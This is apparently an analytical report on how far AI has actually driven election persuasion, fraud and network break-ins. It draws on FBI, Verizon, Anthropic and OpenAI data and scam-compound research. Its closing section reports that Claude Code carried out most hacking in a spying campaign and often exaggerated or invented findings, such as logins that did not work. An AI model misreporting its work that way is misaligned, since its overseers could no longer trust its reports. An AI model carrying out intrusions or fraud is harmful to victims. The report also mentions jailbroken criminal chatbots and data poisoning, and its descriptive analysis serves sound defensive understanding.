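cost per persuaded voter = cost of reaching one person ÷ share of those reached who are persuaded

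An online video advert cost about $0.05 per view at 2024 election prices. Chen and colleagues assumed only 1 per cent of the advert's effect would survive outside the study. That would reduce its lasting effect from 5 percentage points to 0.05, so one viewer in 2,000 would be persuaded, at a cost of $100 per person persuaded. A chatbot conversation cost between $2.39 and $3.68, depending on how the researchers recruited participants. They assumed its full effect would survive, so one person in 20 would be persuaded, at a cost of $48 to $74 per person persuaded.

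On these figures the chatbot is the better buy, but the result depends almost entirely on the two survival rates. Chen and colleagues describe the calculation as a bounding exercise and chose assumptions that favour the chatbot. They had asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much of an advert's effect would survive. The lowest answer was 1 per cent and the median was 14 per cent. Applying the same rates to both methods changes the picture:

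| Share of the study's effect that survives | Cost per person persuaded by advert | Cost per person persuaded by chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $100 | About $4,800 to $7,400 |
| 14% | About $7 | About $340 to $530 |
| 100% | $1 | $48 to $74 |

If the same share of each effect survives, the advert is about 50 to 75 times cheaper, because showing someone an advert costs so much less than getting them to chat. The survival rates probably differ, because someone who chooses to answer a chatbot is paying attention, whereas many people ignore an advert they can't skip. If adverts keep 1 per cent of their effect, the chatbot has to keep more than half to three-quarters of its effect to be cheaper, depending on the recruitment method. If adverts keep 14 per cent, the chatbot is more expensive even if it keeps all of its effect.

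The persuasive effect may be smaller in a real campaign than in the study. Chen and colleagues saw from the transcripts that paid survey-takers were more persuadable, or more willing to engage, than people who came through Meta. In a real campaign, opponents can also reply, and a voter may hear the other side many times over the next five weeks. Chen and colleagues also treat each person persuaded as a vote, but someone can support lower college fees for immigrants without voting for the party that proposes them.

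Scale is a further limit. By their estimate, showing the Meta advert to 130 million American adults would produce about 1.1 million conversations and, at full effect, 57,000 votes, or 570 if only 1 per cent of the effect survived. Even 57,000 votes would be few in a national electorate, but they might be useful to a campaign that could concentrate them in a close state. Hackenburg and colleagues likewise think getting people to take part may be the most important constraint.

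People can, however, take political questions to a chatbot without a campaign paying to reach them. Chen and colleagues cite an estimate that six leading chatbots had 121 million daily users in March 2025, though most of their conversations were presumably not about politics. A voter who starts a political conversation is already past the stage at which all but 73 of the 8,253 people dropped out. But a campaign can't simply take over these conversations, because the company that runs the chatbot decides how it behaves. The company itself, or someone who had poisoned the material the chatbot draws on, would be best placed to exploit them.

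Such conversations can also mislead voters unintentionally. Kapoor and Narayanan note that chatbots often answer election questions incorrectly, and that users get no clear warning of this. A voter who believed a wrong answer about when or where to vote could miss the election, the same result the fake Biden call was meant to produce.

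## Fraud: where the money was lost

Fraud is a better test of predicted AI threats than elections are in one respect, because victims usually know how much money they lost. It is much harder to know whether the thief used AI.

### A forecast of $40 billion

By 2024 the early warnings about impersonation had narrowed to two scenarios, one in which a parent hears a child's cloned voice begging for money and another in which an employee takes orders from a deepfaked executive. The consultancy Deloitte predicted that generative AI could push US fraud losses from $12.3 billion in 2023 to $40 billion by 2027, an increase of about 32 per cent a year.

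Deloitte's $40 billion forecast starts from a 2023 figure that almost certainly consists mostly of ordinary fraud, because people reported losing $12.5 billion to internet crime of every kind that year, according to the US Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI). The $40 billion is therefore not all money that AI would steal. Growth of 32 per cent a year from Deloitte's starting figure gives about $21.4 billion for 2025, and the FBI's total for that year was $20.9 billion. If the two organisations count roughly the same losses, the forecast is on course, but that doesn't show that AI caused the growth. Deloitte also sells advice to banks and, according to the trade publication Biometric Update, thinks firms need AI tools, outside partners and new staff to fight fraud.

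### The Arup video call

Deloitte's forecast opens with a theft that had become the standard example of deepfake fraud. In January 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a London-based design firm, joined a video call with what looked like the company's chief financial officer and other colleagues. Fortune (2024) reported that the employee then sent the fraudsters $25.6 million in 15 transfers.

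The Hong Kong government's *LCQ9*, a written answer to a legislator, describes the fraud without naming the company. The employee first received a phishing email, supposedly from the chief financial officer, with an invitation to discuss confidential transactions. The video call was a recording, so nobody on it could have answered a question. Police believe the fraudsters made it from clips of the executive that anyone could download. The fraudster ended the meeting on a pretext and sent payment instructions by instant message, and the money went to five local bank accounts.

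The criminals used AI for one step of this fraud. That step may still have been decisive, because the employee had been suspicious at first. The rest was business email compromise, an older fraud in which someone breaks into or imitates a business email account to trick a company into sending money to the wrong account.

Hong Kong's police have counted deepfake frauds separately since 2023, so their figures are a useful check on how common these frauds are. By the end of May 2024 the police knew of three cases. One was the Arup case. In another, they had arrested a gang suspected of using face-swaps to apply for HK$200,000 in loans. In the third, which they were investigating, a fake boss on a video call told an employee to transfer nearly HK$4 million. A study had reported a tenfold rise in deepfake scams in the city in the first quarter of 2024. Police recorded one case in that quarter,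 though the study may have counted attempts that nobody reported to them.

Two years later, such cases were still rare. The Hong Kong Legislative Council's *Work Related to Safeguarding Information Security* (2026) records 11,565 technology crimes from January to May 2026, with losses of HK$2.07 billion, and none of them were deepfake scams. But the city's biggest fraud in the first nine months of 2025, which involved HK$145 million, used a deepfake of the victim's acquaintance, according to The Standard's *HK police upgrade Scameter app with AI engine scam rankings*. That one case, out of 32,142, accounted for about 2.6 per cent of the money lost to fraud in the city over those months.

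### The FBI's first count

In 2025 the FBI began to track which crime complaints mentioned AI. Its *2025 IC3 Annual Report* counts 22,364 such complaints, with losses of $893 million. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received 1,008,597 complaints in total that year, with losses of $20.877 billion, so those that mentioned AI made up 2.2 per cent of complaints and 4.3 per cent of losses.

| Type of crime | Total losses | Losses in complaints mentioning AI | AI share |
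|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | $8,649 million | $632 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | $3,047 million | $30 million | 1.0% |
| Fake technical or customer support | $2,135 million | $19 million | 0.9% |
| Romance and other confidence fraud | $929 million | $19 million | 2.0% |
| Government impersonation | $798 million | $7 million | 0.9% |
| All complaints | $20,877 million | $893 million | 4.3% |

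Victims reported losing a little over $5 million to "distress" scams, in which a scammer uses a cloned voice to pose as a relative in trouble. Scammers took about 60 times as much, $311.8 million, by sending couriers to collect cash and gold from victims. People often fail to notice AI, which could make the reported losses from voice cloning too low. That explanation is weaker here than for other kinds of fraud, because anyone who learns that the relative was safe has good reason to suspect a cloned voice.

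Victims whose complaints mentioned AI lost about $40,000 on average, nearly twice the overall average of $20,699. About two-thirds of that gap comes from a different mix of crimes. Investment fraud, which costs far more per victim than most other crimes, made up 19 per cent of the complaints that mentioned AI but only 7 per cent of all complaints. If AI made no difference to the size of the loss and only the mix of crimes differed, the average for complaints mentioning AI would still be about $33,600.

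Some of the remaining gap is within investment fraud, where losses averaged about $145,000 in complaints that mentioned AI, compared with $118,500 across the whole category. AI may have made those scams more effective. Richer gangs may also be more likely to use AI, or people who lost large sums may write fuller complaints, which are more likely to mention it.

### What victims notice

The FBI applies its AI label to any complaint that mentions AI. The label misses many cases, because victims can seldom tell whether a chatbot wrote a message. The FBI says that many victims of investment scams don't realise how much AI may be involved. SecureWorld, a cybersecurity publisher, describes the $893 million as a minimum.

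The figure for complaints that mention AI is not strictly a minimum for fraud that used AI, because a complaint can mention AI when the scammer used none. A fake fund that promised to trade with AI would be counted even if a person had written every message. This may be fairly common. TVB News' *HK logs 20,000 scam cases in Jan-Jun, totalling $3.5bn* (2026) reports that investment fraudsters in Hong Kong usually try to persuade victims to put money into cryptocurrency and AI.

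For AI to be involved in half of the $20.877 billion in reported losses, true AI-related losses would have to be about 12 times the recorded figure. For half of investment fraud losses, they would have to be seven times as high as recorded. Undercounting on that scale is possible. Cryptocurrency investment fraud cost victims $7.2 billion in 2025, and the FBI attributes it largely to organised gangs in Southeast Asia. If all of those gangs used a chatbot somewhere in their work, AI would have played some part in about 35 per cent of all reported losses, before counting any other crime.

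Many victims also never report the fraud. The US Federal Trade Commission estimates that fraud cost Americans nearly $200 billion in 2024, according to the Associated Press' *Takeaways from AP/'FRONTLINE' investigation into how US tech is abused*. The FBI's totals are therefore far too low, but underreporting changes AI's share only if victims of AI-assisted scams are more or less likely than others to report them.

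Police may be slow to produce better statistics. According to the Hong Kong government's *LCQ11*, the city's police count deepfake frauds but keep no figures on AI in blackmail, because they regard AI as just one of the tools a blackmailer can use.

### Inside a scam compound

The best evidence about the Southeast Asian gangs comes from people who worked for them. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 insiders between 2022 and 2025. Most were low-level workers, many of whom the gangs had trafficked and forced to take part.

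They described a scam with three stages. Workers first send "wrong number" texts or dating-site messages in bulk, and drop anyone who seems poor, sceptical or slow to reply. They then spend weeks or months building a friendship or romance with the rest, mentioning in passing that they have done well from investing. Once a victim trusts them, they hand over to senior staff, who direct the victim to a fake trading site, allow a few small withdrawals to build confidence, press for larger deposits, and invent fees when the victim tries to take the money out.

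The equipment can be cheap. One worker had heard that a copy of a trading site, including the source code, cost a little over $200. But the first stage uses up many accounts. Fortune (2025) reported that Meta banned more than 6.8 million WhatsApp accounts linked to scam centres in the first half of 2025.

These scams depend mainly on human labor. *Inside a huge compound on Thailand-Cambodia border where 10,000 workers scammed people* (Wu, 2026) describes a site of about 197 acres where journalists looked through scam scripts that the workers had left behind. Okindo, who was held in another compound, told Reuters that bosses beat workers who missed their targets and shocked them with electric batons (*ChatGPT Was Used 'to Help Scammers Do Their Thing'*, Insurance Journal, 2025).

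In one operation of about 300 people in Myanmar, Gressel and colleagues found that 87 per cent of the staff worked on the first two stages, which consist almost entirely of scripted text conversations. A chatbot could plausibly do much of that work. But these gangs had already used forced labour to reduce the cost of answering replies, the limiting factor in Herley's model. Insiders said trafficked labour still cost less than paying AI companies to automate the conversations.

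### Where chatbots and translation came in

AI entered the compounds mainly as a tool for these workers. Starting in late 2024, Gressel and colleagues asked 34 insiders about AI, and all said their operations used ChatGPT every day. Workers pasted in a victim's messages and copied out a suggested reply. They also used it to translate and to rewrite clumsy drafts in the style of, for example, an upper-class professional. Managers, fearing government surveillance, told them to avoid Chinese models.

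Scammers also routinely used face-swaps in brief video calls to reassure victims that the person in the photographs was real. This casts some doubt on Hong Kong's count of zero deepfake scams in early 2026, since a victim who never suspected the face was fake would have reported an ordinary investment fraud.

Gangs can also buy software that combines these functions. *Deceptive by Design* (2026), by the Washington non-profit C4ADS, which worked with the Associated Press, examined two sets of tools used by scammers in Myanmar and the Philippines. One translates more than 100 languages and includes a chatbot that can help a worker pose as an expert in an unfamiliar industry. The other manages conversations across 15 platforms, sends automated replies, and produces reports on how employees behave. C4ADS thinks these reports may help bosses check whether trafficked workers are meeting their quotas.

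C4ADS could see what the software could do, but not how much extra money it brought in. The Associated Press' *Methodology for AP/'FRONTLINE' investigation into how US tech is abused* lists tens of thousands of leaked files and interviews with 58 victims and three dozen current and former scammers. These sources are strong evidence that the compounds regularly use American AI models, but they are not a random sample of the world's fraud.

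OpenAI's accounts of the scammers it has banned are similar. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a network, probably in the Cambodian city of Poipet, that used ChatGPT to create personas, translate messages and forge images of passports and legal notices. Managers also used ChatGPT to record workers' debts and disciplinary fines. This is the dull administrative work that Hughes and colleagues expected criminals to hand to AI.

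In other cases AI did even less. In Operation Wrong Number, a job scam OpenAI reported on, the scammers used ChatGPT to translate, but the opening messages did not appear to come from OpenAI's models. They were routine texts that would suit any victim, so a template was good enough. Some signs point to greater automation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) described a fake dating agency, also run from Cambodia, that targeted young men in Indonesia and combined manual prompting with an automated chatbot, which OpenAI called an unusual combination.

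OpenAI has said that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as scammers use it to run them, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea*. OpenAI sees only what people do with its own products, and it has a commercial interest in showing that misuse is limited and under control. The ratio also compares numbers of uses rather than amounts of money. One conversation that helps a scammer could cost a victim their savings, and many people who ask about a suspicious message would never have fallen for it.

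### Invoices and fake helpdesks

AI is less obviously useful in the next two costliest frauds. In business email compromise, the fraudster needs to know who pays whom, and can learn this from a genuine invoice in a hijacked mailbox. A chatbot can polish the payment request, but it may be only a few lines long. The average loss is about $123,000 per complaint, so a gang can afford to pay a person to write the email.

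In fake technical support, a scammer poses as a helpdesk and persuades the victim that a computer or bank account is in danger. The scammer may have to keep the frightened victim on the phone and guide them through a payment. A voice model could in principle do this, and the victim might not notice, so the FBI's figure of 0.9 per cent is weak evidence of how often these callers use AI. The couriers who collect gold are much harder to replace with software.

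### Whether AI brings in more money

Widespread use does not show that AI has made fraud more profitable. Gressel and colleagues ran a small trial of the trust-building stage, which most staff in scam compounds work on. For a week, 22 volunteers texted with two partners they believed were human. One was an AI agent, with typing errors and delays added to make it seem human. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded 46 per cent of the volunteers and the human partners persuaded 18 per cent, or about ten people compared with four. Volunteers also reported trusting the AI more.

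However, the human partners were university recruits with six hours' training, not experienced scammers working under threat. Installing a free app is also a much smaller step than sending away one's savings. The trial is good evidence that AI can sustain the conversation, but it provides little evidence about whether a gang would make more money by using it.

Chainalysis, a company that sells tools for tracing cryptocurrency, estimates that scam operations with visible links to sellers of AI tools took in an average of $3.2 million, against $719,000 for those without, according to The Next Web's *Crypto impersonation scams grew 1,400% as AI supercharged fraud*. The AI-linked operations also received about nine times as many transfers a day. Their income was only about four and a half times as high, which suggests that they got less from each transfer and that their advantage was probably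 in reaching more people.

The comparison can't show that AI caused the difference, because large gangs are more likely to buy AI tools in the first place. Chainalysis identified AI users by their cryptocurrency payments to sellers of these tools, according to Investment Executive. This method counts gangs that use ordinary ChatGPT accounts as non-users, so the group without AI may include many AI users, given what the 34 insiders said.

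Total reported losses give a rough test of whether AI made fraud worse. Losses reported to the FBI grew from $4.2 billion in 2020 to $10.3 billion in 2022, or about 57 per cent a year, before most scammers could have used ChatGPT. From 2022 to 2025 they grew by about 27 per cent a year. This slowdown doesn't prove that AI added nothing, because no crime can keep growing by 57 per cent a year indefinitely, and the yearly increase in dollars was slightly larger in the second period. But the figures show no sudden jump that would need AI to explain it. In Hong Kong, total fraud losses fell by 1 per cent in the first half of 2026, when AI models were far better than in 2022.

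### Overtaken or absorbed

Crude methods took more money than the AI frauds that drew the most attention. Deepfaked executives and cloned relatives account for a small part of recorded losses, and undercounting is unlikely to change that ranking. But in the long-running investment scams that cost victims the most, gangs added AI to a scheme that already worked, so these scams are not a case of crude fraud beating AI. Brundage and colleagues' forecast that AI would make familiar attacks cheaper and easier to scale describes this better than the warnings about perfect impersonation do, although how much money AI saves the gangs is still unknown.

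The sceptics' case is strong for the final stage, when the gang extracts the money. Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that gangs trust only their most skilled people with this stage, because one mistake can waste weeks of preparation. A gang that automated every earlier conversation but kept the same number of specialists might have more victims ready to pay than those specialists could handle.

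Their position is weaker on the conversations themselves. By 2025 the main obstacle to automating those was price rather than model capability, and the price of AI could fall below the cost of holding people captive. Police raids also give gangs a reason to automate, because a compound with thousands of workers is harder to hide than a chatbot. If gangs switched for these reasons, fewer people might be trafficked while scam victims lost just as much, so a count of stolen money would not show the change.

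For now, AI is also creating new work for people in these gangs. *Another Dark Side of AI Deepfakes* (Aiello, 2026) describes a surge in advertisements for "models" whose faces are replaced by deepfake software while they talk to victims on video.

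## Break-ins: how attackers got into networks

The predicted high-tech threat to networks was malicious software (malware) written by AI. From 2023, sellers on criminal forums advertised chatbots without safeguards that would supposedly write malware for anyone. According to Hughes and colleagues, journalists covered these products heavily and security companies used the threat in their marketing. Meanwhile, some of the most expensive break-ins of the period began with a deceptive phone call or a stolen password.

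### Three expensive break-ins

In September 2023 hackers disrupted casino operations and card payments at some of the best-known hotels in Las Vegas. Cybersecurity Dive reported that their owner, MGM Resorts, had disclosed it was a social-engineering attack, in which the attackers got in by deceiving people. MGM lost about $100 million and spent less than $10 million on consulting, legal and other fees, according to The Record. Hackers connected to a group called Scattered Spider claimed the attack.

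In April 2025 a ransomware attack hit the British retailer Marks & Spencer. It disrupted online sales, stock tracking and refrigerator monitoring for weeks, at an estimated cost of £300 million, according to the *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*, an annual study by the US telecoms company Verizon. The retailer's chairman, Archie Norman, told members of parliament that the attackers had got in through a sophisticated impersonation.

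Press reports traced both attacks to IT help desks. In *Reading the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, the security blogger jcmunera (2026) writes that groups like Scattered Spider usually call a help desk and persuade a worker to reset the login protection on someone else's account. A cloned voice could in principle help, but a worker who has never spoken to the real employee can't tell whether the voice matches, so a confident caller who knows enough about the employee may do just as well without one.

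The costliest of the three attacks began with a stolen username and password. In February 2024 criminals broke into Change Healthcare, which processes payments for much of the US health system. Pharmacies and hospitals then struggled for weeks to get paid. Andrew Witty, chief executive of its parent company, UnitedHealth, told Congress that the criminals had used the stolen login on a remote-access system that did not require a second proof of identity. UnitedHealth put the cost for 2024 at about $3.1 billion.

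UnitedHealth also paid a $22 million ransom, less than 1 per cent of what the attack cost it. This complicates the sceptics' argument about criminals as small businesses. Trouble collecting money limits a gang's earnings more directly than it limits the damage, because most of the damage comes from the victim's systems being down. Verizon found that 69 per cent of ransomware victims refused to pay, up from 65 per cent a year earlier, and that the median payment fell from $150,000 to $139,875. Over the same period, ransomware's share of all breaches rose from 44 to 48 per cent. Verizon's analysts suspect that gangs are trying to cause as much disruption as possible because fewer victims now pay.

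### What the breach records show

Verizon's study is the best public source on how common each way in is, which three famous cases can't show. It draws on almost a hundred contributors, including police forces, insurers and firms that investigate break-ins. The 2026 edition covers more than 31,000 security incidents in 145 countries between 1 November 2024 and 31 October 2025. More than 22,000 of them were confirmed breaches, in which someone obtained data without permission.

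For the first time in the study's 19 years, attackers got in more often by exploiting software flaws than by using stolen credentials.

| How attackers first got in | 2025 report | 2026 report |
|---|---|---|
| Exploited software flaw | 20% | 31% |
| Stolen credentials | 22% | 13% |
| Phishing | 16% | 16% |
| Pretexting | Not tracked | 6% |

Pretexting means deceiving someone in a live exchange, such as a call to a help desk, whereas a phishing message works without a conversation. Verizon tracked pretexting as a way in for the first time in 2026. This moved some cases out of the stolen credentials category, because a caller often obtains a password and then uses it. Under the old method, the figure for stolen credentials would have been 16 per cent, so the new category accounts for about a third of the fall.

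The ranking also depends on counting only the first step. An attacker who gets in through a flaw may then use stolen passwords to reach other systems. When Verizon counted stolen credentials at any stage of a breach, they appeared in 39 per cent of cases and still ranked first. Its analysts also checked ransomware victims for earlier leaks of their passwords. About 73 per cent had a leak within the year, and half of those had one in the 95 days before the attack. Some of this is surely coincidence, since large companies leak passwords all the time, but criminals do buy leaked passwords to break in.

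A change in data collection may also have raised the figure for software flaws. Verizon gathered more of its 2026 data in bulk from major extortion and spying campaigns. A few campaigns that each used one flaw against hundreds of companies could noticeably raise the figure.

Exploiting a flaw is often as low-tech as using a stolen password, in that it needs no AI. Attackers can reuse tools that other people wrote for flaws that have been public for years. Verizon examined 991 flaws known to be exploited and found that attackers were using nearly half of them almost every day. About 80 per cent of that group had entered the public catalogue of flaws before 2024.

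Slow repairs by defenders explain much of the rise. In 2025 organisations completely fixed only 26 per cent of the flaws that the US government lists as under attack, down from 38 per cent the year before. The median time for a complete fix rose from 32 days to 43. The typical organisation also had more listed flaws to fix, up from 11 to 16. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* also attributes the rise to slow repairs, and notes that the data predate the surge in AI-assisted searches for flaws. Attackers may still have used AI to write some of their tools faster, but the rise can be explained without it.

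### How 31 per cent became a figure about AI

The 31 per cent covers every breach that began with a software flaw, whether or not anyone used AI, but several news reports presented it as a finding about AI. CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster, reported that "AI-detected vulnerabilities" had surpassed stolen credentials in data breaches. The headline of Hackread's *Verizon DBIR* credited AI with helping hackers exploit flaws in 31 per cent of recent breaches. Thailand's computer emergency team, ThaiCERT, repeated the mistake in *Verizon DBIR Report Reveals AI Assisted Exploitation and Cyberattacks* (2026), citing Hackread.

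Verizon's press release probably encouraged the confusion. *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) announced that 31 per cent of breaches start with an exploited flaw "in an AI world". The same bullet point said that AI shortens the time attackers need to exploit a known flaw from months to hours. A hurried reader could easily connect the two claims, although the release also stated that the data came from 2025 and predated the latest models.

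Anyone who believed the headlines would wrongly conclude that by late 2025 AI had become the main way into company networks, overtaking low-tech methods.

In July 2026 IBM announced that one in four malicious breaches were "AI-enabled", based on a study of 602 organisations that suffered breaches between March 2025 and February 2026. The figure could be too high or too low, because IBM sells security products and victims often can't tell what tools an attacker used. It also measures how often attackers used AI, not how much difference it made. According to ASIS International's *Average Cost Of A Data Breach Hits Six Million Dollars*, the most damaging breaches in the study involved impersonation through voice and text-message phishing.

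### What attackers asked AI to do

Verizon got its evidence about AI separately, from Anthropic, which shared data on 793 Claude users it had caught seeking help with hacking. Anthropic sorted their requests using ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques kept by the non-profit MITRE. The catalogue also lists known malicious programs and hacking tools, and the techniques each one uses.

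To measure how unusual the requests were, Verizon's analysts counted the listed programs that could already carry out each technique that someone had used AI for. The median was 55. Fewer than 2.5 per cent of the observations involved a technique with one existing example or none. Most of these users were therefore getting help with things that dozens of existing programs already did, such as disguising files or removing traces of an intrusion.

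The measure can't detect a new technique, because Anthropic could only sort requests into categories already in the catalogue. It also doesn't show that the AI copied an existing program. Newly written code for an old technique might get past security software that recognises the older versions, or might save a programmer a day's work. The median of 55 is good evidence that AI was not enabling new kinds of attack in 2025, but it doesn't measure how much time or money AI saved.

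Phishing is a rough check on whether AI's help made a difference. It accounted for 44 per cent of the AI-assisted techniques for getting into a network, the largest share. Yet it was the first step in 16 per cent of breaches, the same share as the year before. Verizon's analysts suggest that better-written emails may not be fooling more employees. That is plausible, but the number of phishing breaches could still have risen if breaches by other routes grew at the same pace.

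*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) is a longer analysis by Anthropic's staff of nearly the same users. It added a twelfth month of data, which brought the total to 832 accounts banned between March 2025 and March 2026. The two studies overlap so much that their agreement is not independent confirmation.

About 67 per cent of the account holders sought help with developing malware, and almost as many wanted help with hiding files or code. Only 54 (6.5 per cent) used AI to move from one computer to another inside a network they had already entered. Most used AI to prepare for attacks and carried them out in other ways.

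Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, adding points for how threatening the user seemed, how much the model had contributed, and how much harm had resulted or could have resulted. The 54 users who used AI to move through networks scored 56.4 on average, compared with 46.8 for all users. Between the first and second halves of the year, the share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33 to 56 per cent.

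The score measures how worrying a case looks. Someone who wrote working malware and never used it could still score highly, because Guru and colleagues wanted to notice such people early. The rise to 56 per cent therefore does not mean that more break-ins succeeded. In the slightly smaller set of accounts that Verizon used, fewer than 1 per cent were rated high or critical, so the change was mostly from low risk to medium.

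How Anthropic chose the accounts also affects what the figures mean. It banned many more accounts than these 832, but included only those with enough detail to match to the catalogue. That probably favours people who did a lot with Claude over those who asked one question. The figures also exclude everyone who escaped detection or used another company's model.

Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise. It could explain the whole rise only if Anthropic's chance of catching a medium-risk user, relative to its chance of catching a low-risk one, had grown about two and a half times in six months. That would be a large improvement, but a possible one for a company that was building new detection tools during the year.

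Users' requests also changed in the second half of the year. Requests for help with developing tools fell by 12 per cent and with phishing by 8.6 per cent, while requests to find user accounts on a system, which usually come after a break-in, rose by 8.9 per cent. These changes are modest, and probably reflect both a real shift in behaviour and the use of new detection tools.

The number of techniques also doesn't show how an attacker combines them. One group that had an AI agent carry out much of a spying campaign received the maximum risk score of 100, although dozens of medium-risk users used about as many techniques.

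### Why beginners stuck to ready-made scripts

Anthropic's study includes only criminals who used AI, so it can't show how many criminals do. Hughes and colleagues instead studied what criminals tell each other. They used a University of Cambridge collection of more than 100 million posts from criminal forums and chat channels, going back over 15 years. They searched it for terms such as "GPT", "Claude" and "vibe coding" (describing a program in ordinary language and letting AI write it). They kept only discussions that began on or after 1 November 2022, which left 97,895 threads up to December 2025.

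Software then grouped the threads by subject. It identified 11 subjects related to AI, none of which drew more than 100 new threads in a month. The true numbers were higher, because the software could not sort many of the threads. In a test on forum sections devoted to AI, it left 44 per cent unsorted.

Two researchers also studied 3,203 threads closely. They chose 300 at random and 300 from across the subjects, and used an AI model to pick the other 2,603 for their relevance to AI-assisted coding. About a fifth of the model's choices were irrelevant. The rest were long, detailed discussions of coding, which were rare on the forums as a whole. Hughes and colleagues write that these threads alone would have given a "wholly misleading" picture. One of the researchers read more than 20,000 further discussions to get a better sense of ordinary conversation.

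Most of the people who used AI were trying to get rich quickly rather than hacking. For instance, they filled websites with AI-written articles to earn advertising money, or sold e-books that ChatGPT had largely written. The skilled programmers whom AI helped were often working on legitimate projects. The researchers found no credible account of anyone using AI to discover a new software flaw or meaningfully improve malware.

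The chatbots for criminals also disappointed their users. People asked for free access and speculated about the future of hacking, but hardly anyone described using them successfully. The apparent developers of one chatbot that got a lot of press coverage conceded that it was just an unrestricted chatbot, and that anyone could get the same results from ChatGPT with a well-known trick.

Beginners got the least out of AI, although in theory they had the most to gain. AI will write code for someone who can't program, but that person can't tell whether the code works or which part to fix when it fails. One forum user pointed out that a beginner would struggle even to ask the chatbot for the right fix. A ready-made script avoids much of this difficulty because someone else has already tested it. Criminals sell these scripts, and give them away once they become less effective.

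A revised version of the study extends the data to 10 July 2026, although the team read only 575 of the newer threads closely. From January, large numbers of people on the forums began using Claude for programming, as legitimate programmers did. They still used it mainly for ordinary software, and beginners still complained that they couldn't get anything useful from it. A common new type of post came from people who had finished a program with AI's help but couldn't make money from it. This fits the sceptics' argument well, since the remaining obstacle for these people was commercial rather than technical.

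The study covers forums that anyone can join, and closed gangs may behave differently. A criminal who found a profitable use for AI would also have good reason to keep it secret. Hughes and colleagues answer that successful methods on these forums have usually led to a trade in tools and guides, and they found no such trade for AI-assisted hacking. That reasoning is convincing for small-time criminals, who make money by selling to each other, but much less so for a ransomware gang that has no wish to help its competitors.

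The forum study is also compatible with Anthropic's figure of 67 per cent. Anthropic chose its accounts because their owners were engaged in malicious hacking, so it is unsurprising that most wanted malware. Such people would be a small minority on the forums. The Anthropic study also did not establish how often the malware worked.

### Sloppier attacks, and faster ones

Selena Larson, a researcher at the email-security company Proofpoint, told a conference in Dublin in November 2026 that her team often finds AI-written malware with code that fails to run. In some of it, the comments in the code describe one action but the program does another. Larson rejected the idea that AI automatically makes people better at hacking, calling it "marketing nonsense" (Coker, 2026, *Hackers' Overreliance on AI Can Result in Weaker Cyber-Attacks*).

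Larson's clearest example is a group that Proofpoint calls TA4903, which specialises in business email compromise. It used to send convincing messages posing as US government bodies. Since it began using AI, the text of its emails often doesn't match the subject line or attachments, and some emails are blank. Its fake websites have become simpler and look alike, which makes them easier to spot. Larson thinks even flawless grammar can make a message suspicious, because real colleagues make mistakes.

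She described similar problems in a more advanced attack. In August 2026, Proofpoint observed attackers combining three flaws in the Chrome browser, using code they had written with AI. The code often misbehaved and generated so much suspicious activity that defenders could easily identify it. Still, the combination worked, though unreliably, and a target without good monitoring might not have noticed the attack.

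These examples come from attacks that Proofpoint caught and recognised as AI-made. Competent AI-written malware would look much like a skilled programmer's work, so Larson's sample probably contains too many failures. Sloppy attacks can also be profitable. If AI lets a group send ten times as many emails and each is a third as likely to succeed, the group still gets more than three times as many victims. TA4903 may have made more money by sending worse emails, though Larson's account doesn't include its earnings.

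Larson accepts that AI has made attacks faster and easier to carry out at scale. Other security companies reached similar conclusions in 2026. Sophos (2026), drawing on its work for more than 625,000 customers, reported that AI was shortening attacks but had not yet produced new types. THE Journal's *Studies Suggest AI Is Accelerating Familiar Cyber Attacks* (2026) summarises research including one set of completed investigations in which 75 per cent of cases involved the misuse of someone's identity or access rights, the same kind of weakness that let criminals into Change Healthcare.

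By contrast, the same round-up describes an AI system built by the security company Palo Alto Networks that searched 3,915 open-source software projects in two months and confirmed 14,090 flaws, 99.4 per cent of them previously unreported. Defenders ran this search, but it shows that finding flaws no longer has to be slow or expensive.

A supply of new flaws would help attackers more against some targets than others. Many companies are already easy to enter through old flaws. Verizon found that 60 to 70 per cent of the listed flaws in organisations' systems were still open a week after detection, and that this had barely changed in years despite more effort and better tools. An attacker who can already choose among several unrepaired flaws gains little from another. A new flaw would be more useful against a bank that repairs every known flaw within days, because old tools won't get an attacker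 in and the new flaw might.

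## Attacks that AI agents carried out themselves

Verizon's breach figures end in October 2025. In November, Anthropic disclosed a spying campaign in which an AI agent had done most of the hacking. Over the following year, criminals used agents to attack governments, online shops and banks. These attacks are the best evidence that low-tech methods are losing their lead in hacking, but the agents often got in through the same weaknesses that people had exploited for years.

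### Spies first, then criminals

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed a group using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to break into other organisations' networks. The company's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group and counts about 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group got into only a handful of them.

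People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as the move from research to attack and the choice of data to take. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the hands-on work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving its work. But Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, for instance by reporting logins that didn't work, so the operators had to check everything. Anthropic gave no estimate of the damage. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026) reports that independent researchers disputed Anthropic's account because the company had not published technical traces that others could check.

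The evidence is much better for the next major case, in which someone broke into nine Mexican government agencies between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026. Investigators later recovered records from the attacker's own servers. Check Point Research describes a single operator whose 1,088 instructions led AI to run 5,317 commands, or about five per instruction. Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government* instead describes a small group, and reports that Claude generated and ran about 75 per cent of the remote activity. People were probably more closely involved than in the spying campaign, judging by these figures.

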